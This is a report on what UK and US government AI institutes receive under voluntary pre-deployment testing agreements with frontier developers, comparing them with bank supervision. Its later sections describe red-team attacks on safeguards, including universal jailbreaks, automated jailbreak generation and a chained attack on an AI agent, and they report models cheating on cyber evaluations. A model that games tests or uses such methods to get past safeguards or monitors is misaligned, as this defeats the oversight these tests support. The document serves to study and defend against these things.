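# What government AI institutes receive under voluntary pre-deployment agreements with AI developers

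## The two institutes, and the comparison with bank supervision

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test the most capable AI models, in many cases before the public can use them. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. They give the institutes access to their models under memoranda of understanding and similar voluntary agreements, though no law requires them to. Pre-deployment evaluation is testing done before a model is released to outside users.

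### Why governments want to test before release

A developer trains a model on a vast quantity of text and code, then finds out largely by trial what it can do. Many useful abilities can also be misused. A model that is good at repairing software will usually be good at finding security flaws in it, and one that can coach a student through a laboratory procedure may be able to coach someone who intends harm. After release, anyone can look for such abilities. If the developer has also published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), nobody can withdraw the model.

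Developers run their own tests, but in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) the UK government gave several reasons not to rely on them alone. Developers' safety research had no common standard of quality. Most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require secret national security knowledge that only a government can provide. Ministers set the new institute the fairly modest aim to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI.

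Three years later the worry has grown. On 30 November 2026 AISI released *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), in which its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, briefed him on the risks. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute holds that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

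### What a test consists of

In most tests, evaluators either measure a dangerous ability or attack the safeguards that are supposed to keep people from using it.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes several ways of measuring an ability. The one that takes the fewest resources is a bank of questions in a subject such as chemistry or computer security. A second AI model grades the answers using a rubric written by human experts, and the institute calibrates those grades against human ones. To measure abilities that involve taking actions, the evaluators connect the model to software tools and give it a task. A common format is the "capture the flag" challenge, where the model must find a hidden item inside a target computer system. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the item or does not.

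Other methods require people. Domain experts probe how far the model will help with the steps of a particular crime, or how far it gets with an open-ended goal such as making a lot of money. A human uplift study compares how well people do a task with the model's help against how well others do it with existing tools such as internet search. This comes closest to testing what a government cares about, which is whether the model makes a person more dangerous than a search engine already does, but it is slow and hard to design. AISI has started with automated tests and moved to the expensive ones when the early results looked worrying.

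A raw score means little without something to set it against, so AISI also gives its tests to humans and to other leading models.

Safeguards are measures to prevent misuse of a model, such as trained refusals, filters, user monitoring and account bans. Many developers add a classifier, a separate model that scores requests or answers and blocks those it rates as harmful. Evaluators test safeguards by trying to get harmful answers past them. The UK government planned for this work to range from attacking a complete system to closely studying a single component. If an attack succeeds, the developer can fix the weakness before release.

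It is hard to test a model's safeguards and measure its capabilities at the same time. If a model refuses every question about pathogens, evaluators learn something about its safeguards but almost nothing about how much biology it could supply if someone bypassed them. Developers therefore often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre.

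Even then, a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the evaluators haven't found the prompt, tools or extra training that would bring it out. Evaluators call this search "elicitation", and the AI Security Institute admits it has a long way to go before it could claim to draw out as much as a well-motivated attacker might. It also thinks the science is too young for an independent test to certify a system as safe. Finding a dangerous ability is therefore much stronger evidence than failing to find one.

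### AISI and CAISI in late 2026

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, building on an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce, and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That may be out of date, since the department listed on Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech given in October by the minister for AI, is Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Either way, AISI is part of a ministry and, unlike many regulators, has no separate legal status.

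The US AI Safety Institute began under President Biden within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 had renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The second change follows the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence, which Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The agreements with developers that the centre announced in May 2026 use the earlier name, CAISI.

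CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News. That would put AISI's budget at roughly $80 million a year. The British government then promised AISI a further £120 million (about $161 million) in its October 2026 budget, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in Hürriyet Daily News. By that estimate, the new money alone equals about two years of AISI's existing budget, or sixteen years of CAISI's. Most of the leading developers are American, so the institute with less money is in the same country as most of them.

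CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. One lasted days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might soften findings to suit the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more weight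 and funding.

Congress could make CAISI harder to rename or redirect by giving it a basis in statute. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorize its funding, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without a statute, an administration can make either change with little more than an instruction, and it has recently done some of both.

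CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST, including some of advanced models that the developers had not released. The centre has stopped publishing its reports, which makes it harder for outsiders to see the results of this work. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped, according to ABC News.

Neither institute licenses models or can block their release. When the UK government founded AISI, it said the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe, and would take no responsibility for release decisions. NIST says CAISI's agreements support "voluntary product improvements". If either institute found something alarming in a model a week before launch, it could tell the developer and its own government, but the developer would still decide whether to launch.

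### The model, time with it, and information about it

"Access" is a loose word in this field, and it covers things that a developer can grant or withhold separately.

A developer can give an institute three things: access to a particular version of the model, time to test it, and information about it. The AI Security Institute names tight timelines, especially before release, as a key difficulty in doing rigorous work. An institute with an excellent version of the model but only a few days to use it will mostly run automated tests. The information can include how the developer trained the model, what its own tests found, which safeguards will be in place at launch, and what worried the people who worked on it. A company could lend an institute a model for months without providing any documents, or brief officials at length about a model they never use.

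Information affects how useful the other two are. Suppose an institute's testers get a model to solve three hacking challenges out of ten, while the developer's own team, with better tools and more practice, got it to solve eight. Seeing the developer's figure would show the testers that their method fell short. Without it, they may report that the model about to go on sale is weaker than it is.

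In its 2023 paper, the British government noted that developers lacked clear channels for sharing information with it. It suggested that AISI might help set up a process for companies to disclose information about their systems to the bodies responsible for public safety. It proposed that AISI's own channels be voluntary.

### Examining a product and examining a firm

The Associated Press compared AI testing with the work of the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets standards. AISI and CAISI do something like the crash tests, in that they try to find out how a product behaves under stress, but they do not set binding standards. Like crash testers, they can do much of their work without knowing who at the company approved a particular safety feature.

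Bank supervisors, by contrast, have a standing legal right to see a bank's records and question its people, and they use it to examine the firm. The main supervisor in Britain is the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England. In the United States, the Federal Reserve shares the job with other agencies. A supervisor who is uneasy about a bank's mortgages learns less from reading a mortgage contract than from asking how the bank decided whom to lend to, what losses its own analysts expect, whether anybody objected, and whether the objection reached the board.

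Similar questions arise at AI companies, and testing a model does not answer them. A test cannot show whether the developer had already seen a worse result and discounted it, or had let a launch date decide an argument about safeguards. It also reveals little about how carefully the company handles a model before release, since a model could do well in every government test even if its developer ran experiments unsafely. Safe handling has become a more pressing concern because models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing in 2026, as Hürriyet Daily News noted.

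The British government now wants international agreement on guardrails that include independent experts being able to check that developers are managing the risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That would mean checking what a firm does, whereas the same announcement offers companies AISI's help with independent evaluation of their models.

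Three items that a bank must show its supervisor make it possible to measure the distance between the two kinds of examination.

The first is the internal risk assessment, a firm's own analysis, written for its decision-makers, of how dangerous something is and whether its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 provided for such reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and on its safeguards. An internal advisory group reviews the reports before making a recommendation to the company's leadership.

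Governance records are the board and committee papers, minutes, decision memos and internal audit reports that show who decided what, and on what advice. OpenAI's board, for example, has had a Safety and Security Committee since 2024. If that committee discussed a launch, the minutes would be a governance record, but even a detailed published account of the launch would not.

Risk staff are employees who assess, challenge or audit the company's risks, not the engineers who build the model or its safeguards. In early 2024, Anthropic announced such a team, called Alignment Stress-Testing, to look for flaws in the company's own safety methods and evaluations. An institute that speaks only to the engineers who built a safeguard will hear how it is meant to work, but risk staff may give a different account. A bank supervisor could insist on hearing from the risk staff too.

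## What the agreements promise, and how much of them is public

Unlike a bank supervisor, whose powers are set out in public statutes, AISI and CAISI have only what developers agree to give them. For most of those agreements, the public has little more than a press release. The British government has published three memoranda in full, though they deal mainly with other matters. None of the five agreements that CAISI has announced appears to be public in full.

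### CAISI's agreements with five developers

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) announced a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for giving the institute access to the company's "major new models" "prior to and following" their release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

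The quoted wording is the most specific public statement of what the two companies agreed to, but its terms are vague. A "major" model could include or exclude a cheaper version of an existing one. "Prior to" release could mean three months before or a few hours before. "Access" could mean the chat window that customers get or a copy with the safeguards off. Outsiders can't tell whether the memoranda settle these questions.

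The public also cannot tell how the agreements have changed since 2024. NIST had linked the 2024 memoranda to President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The partnerships continued, and in May 2026 NIST announced that CAISI had renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said that the work with Anthropic and OpenAI was continuing under "updated MOUs", Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Neither statement described the changes. The phrase about access before and after release therefore comes from a description of the superseded memoranda. The new versions probably still provide for both, because NIST describes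 CAISI's agreements in general as allowing evaluation at both stages.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement is more detailed than the one from 2024, but much of it describes what CAISI does in practice rather than what the companies have agreed to do. NIST says that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, but this doesn't show that any developer has to do so, or that all five do.

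NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations on the same day it announced the three new agreements, so the figure can't measure what those agreements have produced. The figure may also include tests of released models, because it directly follows a sentence about testing both before and after release. Some of the evaluations were certainly of unreleased models, but NIST did not say how many.

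The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret information about, say, weapons or foreign hacking methods. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. A developer that signs with CAISI may therefore be showing its model to other parts of the government. One stated purpose of the agreements is to give officials a clear view of "the state of international AI competition", a different emphasis from the 2024 announcement, which referred to "safe and trustworthy AI innovation".

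Microsoft published its own account on the same day, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026), which reads more like a description of a research partnership. The company announced agreements with both CAISI and AISI that include testing its frontier models and assessing their safeguards, but most of the detail is about methods. Microsoft will work with CAISI to develop shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing, in which evaluators look for ways to make a system fail or cause harm. It will work with AISI to study how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. Microsoft did not say when either institute would receive a model, or in what form.

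By 11 May, the Commerce Department's page announcing the three new agreements showed an error message, and the link later led to CAISI's general website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

No one appears to have obtained the agreements themselves under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets people request government records. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs Congress, quoted the 2024 press release when it described the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements in July 2026. It added that these agreements had not provided for public transparency about the tests or covered every frontier developer. Meta, for example, is in neither of NIST's announcements.

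### The three British memoranda

Britain looks much more open because it publishes its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but they are short and contain almost nothing about what AISI gets before a model's release. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that people could read "the full details" of the memoranda on the government's website. His answer is in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records.

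The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed all three, and they are mostly about using AI in public services, attracting investment and supporting science. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the first on 13 February 2025, and the government published it the next day. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) deals with AISI in a single paragraph, which says the department and Anthropic "will continue their research collaboration" on what AI systems can do, what security risks they pose and how to reduce those risks. It does not mention access to models or testing before release.

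The OpenAI memorandum of July 2025 is looser still. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to work together to understand and mitigate risks. This "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI, work to spread knowledge of model capabilities across government, safety research, and the development of safeguards. The word "may" means that neither side has to start the information programme.

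They have been slow to use the memorandum in other areas. More than seven months after the signing, the department told a consultancy called Valliance, in answer to a freedom of information request, that it had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum", according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026). The request seems to have been about trials of OpenAI's products in public services, so the answer doesn't show that AISI's safety testing had stopped. If anything, it suggests that the department doesn't regard AISI's testing as done under the memorandum.

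Google DeepMind's memorandum, published on 11 December 2025, is the only one of the three with a statement about access. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company will provide AISI with "priority technical access to its frontier models". It will also exchange technical information with AISI about what frontier models can do and how they affect the world, including signs that AI progress is speeding up. The arrangement runs for 36 months, to about the end of 2028.

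The text does not define "priority", which might mean access before the public, access before other outside researchers, or just a quick reply to requests. The phrase also appears in a sentence about joint research, for which access after release would often be enough. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), also links access to research. It presents the memorandum as a step beyond testing into "more foundational" research, such as ways to monitor a model's written reasoning, and offers access to proprietary models, data and ideas to speed that research up.

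All three memoranda are voluntary and have no legal force, so a company could stop cooperating at any time and the government would have no claim against it.

### The terms on which AISI tests models

AISI was testing models well before any of these documents existed. At the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that governments and companies would work together to test new models before release, but the government does not seem to have published a text of what the companies had agreed. Isaac and Larter say Google DeepMind's testing partnership with AISI began that month, two years before the company's memorandum. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, some before release and some after, in what Narayan called "voluntary collaboration" with developers.

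The AI Security Institute (AISI) very probably has separate written terms with at least some developers for that testing. It has acknowledged that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Companies rarely share such material without a confidentiality agreement, and the published memoranda contain nothing that would serve as one. All three memoranda also allow for binding agreements, and Google DeepMind's refers to "existing or future" ones, though this is weak evidence because lawyers often add such clauses as a precaution. AISI has also worked with several competing companies for three years, which seems hard to do under the published texts alone.

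Any separate terms could take several forms, from one standing contract per company to a new letter for each model. With letters, AISI would have to negotiate for each model, probably with a launch date approaching, rather than being able to expect the next one under an existing contract.

Ministers have also been reluctant to name the models that AISI receives. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it tests or has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aims to publish results where it can (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

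The commercial argument is strong for an unannounced model, since even confirming a test could reveal a launch date. It is weaker here, because the MP asked about access to each company's most recent models before "public release". For a model already on sale, a yes or no would reveal little about the company's plans, but it would reveal which companies had not cooperated, and a government that depends on their goodwill may not want to embarrass them.

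A minister partly departed from this line in a Commons exchange in May 2026, recorded by Westminster Brief, saying that AISI had "engaged with all the frontier companies prior to the deployment of models" and giving Anthropic's Mythos as an example. Taken literally, that would answer January's question for all four companies. But "engaged" could cover anything from weeks of testing to a phone call, and the minister didn't list the companies.

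### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, four weeks after CAISI announced its new agreements, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which opened another route for the US government to see models early. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of the order concerns the defence of government computer systems. Section 3, on access to models, covers only those with "advanced cyber capabilities", so it would not cover a model whose only dangerous capabilities were in biology.

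Trump gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities. They also had to choose a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

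Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company building a model that it suspects is very good at breaking into computers could ask the government whether the model meets the threshold. If it does, the company could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners. They might be companies that run critical infrastructure, such as electricity networks, which could then find and repair their weaknesses before attackers could use the model.

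The 30 days in the order is a maximum, so a developer who gave the government two days would still meet the wording. The period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be before the public launch. The order sets no minimum for this period or for the time between the partner release and the public launch. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to identify the risks, and that the scheme would have gaps if major developers stayed out or the government defined covered models too narrowly.

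Access would come with "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These mostly protect the developer, which needs some assurance that officials won't leak a valuable unreleased model or use it for an unrelated purpose. The same requirements could prevent officials from telling the public, or perhaps even another agency, what they had found. The order leaves the details to the framework.

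The order does not provide for access to a developer's documents or staff. The Congressional Research Service suggested that participating companies might face "more probing questions" about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of the company's own attacks on it. Officials could ask such questions, but the order would not oblige a company to answer.

The final clause of section 3 bars reading the section as authorizing a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. The clause doesn't limit powers that the government holds under other laws. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so even with a voluntary scheme for early access, the government has not always left release to the developer.

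CAISI's role is unclear. In May, NIST announced that the centre would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. The June order doesn't mention CAISI. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of the work, with NIST's director as one of several people to consult about the design. The NSA director does not have to consult NIST before designating a model.

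The public texts don't establish how the NSA and CAISI would divide testing, and a developer's model might go to both agencies or to only one. CAISI's informal reporting line to a White House office makes it harder still to know who receives its findings. One sensible division would be for the NSA to test cyber capabilities under the order while CAISI continued to test for a wider range of risks under its own agreements. The two could share results through the TRAINS Taskforce.

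### The framework that the White House has not published

The framework should have settled many of these questions. An official said on 3 August that it was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House did not release the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

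There is good reason to keep the benchmark secret, because a developer that knew the exact tests and threshold could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. Those risks hardly apply to how long the government may keep a model, which agencies may use it, or what a company must do if it joins. The administration seems to accept some of this distinction. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified and the framework itself is not, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), but the administration has still withheld the framework.

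Some companies know more about the rules than the public does. Constantin reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and run, were largely absent from the preview. A company that has read the rules can plan a launch around them, while a smaller rival may not know that its model is close to the threshold. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for the rules to be published.

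The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the first release came within days and ran to 132 pages, nearly all of them blanked out. The pages showed that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions, but not much else.

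Marcus describes the framework as a way of deciding which models companies may release. That goes further than the order, whose licensing clause rules out using section 3 to make approval compulsory. The finished framework may be as voluntary as the order requires, or it may contain conditions that make it difficult in practice for companies to refuse. Without the text, neither critics nor the administration can show whether it is regulation in disguise.

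The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in the lawsuit in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still unpublished as of early November.

### Promises, options and unknowns

The table below separates what the public texts present as settled (second column) from what they only allow or describe as common practice (third column).

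| Arrangement | Stated as settled | Optional, or common practice | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI with Anthropic and OpenAI, 2024, later renegotiated | Access to major new models before and after release, in the 2024 wording | Models with reduced safeguards | The original and current texts; what changed |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Evaluation before and after release | Models with reduced safeguards; classified testing; evaluators from other agencies | The full texts; any minimum time or required documents |
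| UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | Continued research with AISI | Further joint projects | Any separate terms for testing |
| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | Collaboration on capabilities and risks | An information-sharing programme; safety research | Any separate terms for testing |
| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" for AISI; exchange of technical information | Work on national cyber resilience | What "priority" means; any separate terms for testing |
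| AISI with Microsoft, May 2026 | Research on evaluating capabilities and safeguards | None stated | The full text; when AISI receives models |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Officials must create a benchmark and a framework | Developers may give up to 30 days' access before release to trusted partners | The framework, the threshold and which companies take part |

Even the entries in the second column are weaker than they look. The British memoranda have no legal force, and outsiders cannot check whether the American agreements have any. The only firm duty in Executive Order 14409 required officials to set up a scheme that is voluntary for developers.

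None of the public wording gives either institute a right to a developer's internal risk assessments, its governance records or interviews with its risk staff. The closest provision is in the Google DeepMind memorandum, which covers the exchange of technical information about what models can do and how they affect the world. Unpublished terms might go further. If they do, the institutes have obtained something valuable without telling the public, and other developers have no published standard to match.

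## Which versions of a model the institutes can test, and with what tools

The public texts of the agreements rarely define "access", so the best evidence of what AISI and CAISI receive comes from accounts of particular tests. The two fullest accounts are from Anthropic and OpenAI, both published in September 2025. They describe giving the institutes models that would comply with harmful requests, safeguards still in development, and the ability to see the internal workings of those safeguards as they ran. Neither company mentions letting an institute retrain a model or keep a copy of one.

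### Six levels of access

The version of a new model that a developer supplies heavily affects what an evaluator can find out, such as how much the model could help someone produce a dangerous pathogen.

The shallowest access is to the public product, the chat window or programming interface that customers use. Testing it shows what a would-be criminal would face, with every filter, monitor and ban working together. It is a poor way to measure ability, because refusals can hide what the model can do, and the evaluator can't tell whether a refusal came from the model's training or from a filter. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that limits on customers' usage can also keep evaluators from running enough tests for a statistically reliable result. Such limits matter more for AI agents, which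 work through a task in many steps. AISI found in 2026 that allowing agents more computing power changed how capable they appeared.

If the developer turns off the classifiers around the model, the evaluator can test the model's trained refusals by themselves. Turning the classifiers back on one at a time then shows how much protection each one adds, and may reveal that a product that looks well defended depends on a single classifier. Even with all the classifiers off, the trained refusals still keep the evaluator from seeing what information the model could provide.

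A helpful-only model is trained to comply, without the training that makes a model refuse, so the evaluator can ask about the pathogen and have an expert mark the answer. This gives a better estimate of the harm that could follow if someone defeated all the safeguards. It also helps evaluators test the safeguards against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to produce what its safeguards should stop. A tester who thinks a jailbreak has worked can compare the answer with the helpful-only model's, since some jailbreaks probably yield answers that sound alarming but are useless.

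With any of these versions, the evaluator may see only finished answers. Internal signals, such as classifier scores and log-probabilities, show more about how the system handled a request. If a classifier blocks two requests, the tester sees the same result twice, but the scores may show that one of them nearly got through. Log-probabilities, the model's numerical estimates of how likely each next piece of text is, can help the evaluator estimate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

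A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can also help evaluators distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is refusing or underperforming, as Charnock and colleagues note. It may also help when a model succeeds, because evaluators can't tell from the score alone whether the model solved the problem or found a way round it. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability.

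Fine-tuning means training the model further, in this case on data the evaluator chooses. It can bring out abilities that prompting misses, and it shows what a thief might achieve by fine-tuning a stolen copy. It also tests safeguards that rely on removing dangerous material from the training data, since somebody else may be able to train the model on that material later. In October 2026 AISI found that this kind of filtering worked well in biological models with public weights, but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. When the UK government set up the institute, it listed secure fine-tuning methods among the tools the institute might develop.

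An evaluator with a model's weights can inspect its activations, the numbers that pass through the model as it works, for signs of abilities or intentions that never appear in its answers. It can also alter those numbers to see whether dangerous behaviour emerges. According to Charnock and colleagues, attacks of this kind can uncover things that questioning the model misses. An institute with its own copy could also repeat a test a year later without asking the developer or revealing what it was looking for.

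Evaluators can do much of their inspection of a model without holding a copy of it. A developer can let them read the model's internals through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. Specialists call either arrangement "white-box" access. With "black-box" access, the evaluator only supplies inputs and sees outputs. A promise of white-box access could therefore mean a copy of the model or a closely supervised connection to it.

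### The tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of work with both institutes, which began as consultations and became ongoing access at various stages of development. The work focused mainly on Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic uses to detect and stop jailbreaks. The institutes tested several versions of the classifiers with models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and continued testing afterwards.

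Anthropic gave testers prototypes of its safeguards before deploying them, along with model configurations ranging from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against progressively stronger defences. They also had helpful-only versions for measuring capabilities and scoring harmful answers, and they could see the classifiers' scores directly. Anthropic shared internal documents about the safeguards too, so testing involved less guesswork.

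The government testers found several kinds of weakness, including universal jailbreaks, which each work for many different harmful requests. After one of these, Anthropic restructured its safeguards, because patching that one attack would have left similar ones possible. The testers also built an automated system that turned a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. AISI has continued this work and in February 2026 introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

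A redesign is good evidence that the access mattered, because a fault in the design would have been harder to find by attacking only the finished product, where one layer can hide the failure of another. But Anthropic didn't publish the number of weaknesses or any success rates, and it mostly described the two institutes together, so outsiders can't tell whether AISI and CAISI received the same things.

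### The tests of OpenAI's safeguards and ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI separated the institutes' work more clearly. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI would test a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would test it again.

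For this work, AISI had helpful-only variants with some guardrails removed. OpenAI let AISI turn off particular mitigations to examine one part of the system at a time, and built custom configurations in response to what AISI found. AISI could also read the chains of thought of OpenAI's safety monitors, models that check for dangerous content. Seeing why a monitor let something through makes it much easier for testers to decide where to look next.

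This led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by correcting its policy enforcement or retraining its classifiers. Several faults came from how parts of the product worked together, and let harmful material through without triggering moderation. AISI found these by testing the whole product, which is a reason to keep testing at the shallow levels even when deeper access is available.

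The number of reports is hard to interpret. According to Computer Weekly, AISI has found a way past every system it has tested, so the effort an attack takes is more informative than whether one exists. AISI thought that effort had risen substantially by the end of its work with OpenAI. By then, universal attacks required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off so many moderation flags that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished.

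AISI itself could continue because OpenAI had disabled account bans for it. OpenAI says that this and the other special access exposed some failures that would have been much harder for a malicious user to find. That claim is reasonable, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in making it. Deep access helps testers find more faults faster, but it makes the test less like a real attack, so an institute that wants to know how safe the public is also needs to test the ordinary product.

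An institute can find serious security flaws by testing the ordinary product, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. Early access helped CAISI understand how the system fitted together, and it later found two previously unknown flaws by attacking the released version. Other protections at first seemed to make the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined the flaws with a separate attack on the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

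The best-documented American finding therefore came after the product was in use, though early access seems to have contributed to it. CAISI needed people who understood both conventional hacking and AI agents, and it used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the problem.

The institutes have confirmed the collaborations, but in much less detail than the companies. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits both developers with providing the "in-depth model access" that the work required. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says the companies made concrete security improvements as a result of CAISI's work, and refers readers to the companies' websites for details. The companies therefore largely decided what to tell the public about tests of their own products.

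### What the institutes have received in 2026

Testing with filters off is now normal for cyber capabilities. Anthropic says it is standard to run such evaluations without the cyber safeguards that accompany its released models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (1 December 2026) is the latest example. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks, and Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both models broke into it in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

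Testing the models without safeguards measures what they can do, but gives little evidence of what a customer could get them to do. OpenAI reports, based on internal and external testing, that GPT-6 Astra is significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model could well be more dangerous without its safeguards but harder to misuse when they are in place.

AISI has also tested particular checkpoints. In November 2025 it published an evaluation of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) that covered a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026 it tested a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, about a month after the model's launch. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), the new checkpoint solved one simulated attack in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed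 before, in three of ten. It outperformed earlier versions of Mythos, so an institute that knows only a model's name may not know which version's abilities it has measured.

The institute's access also extends beyond the models. In July 2026, AISI described attacking frontier AI companies' internal monitors. These tests are relevant to risks inside a developer that testing the public product would miss.

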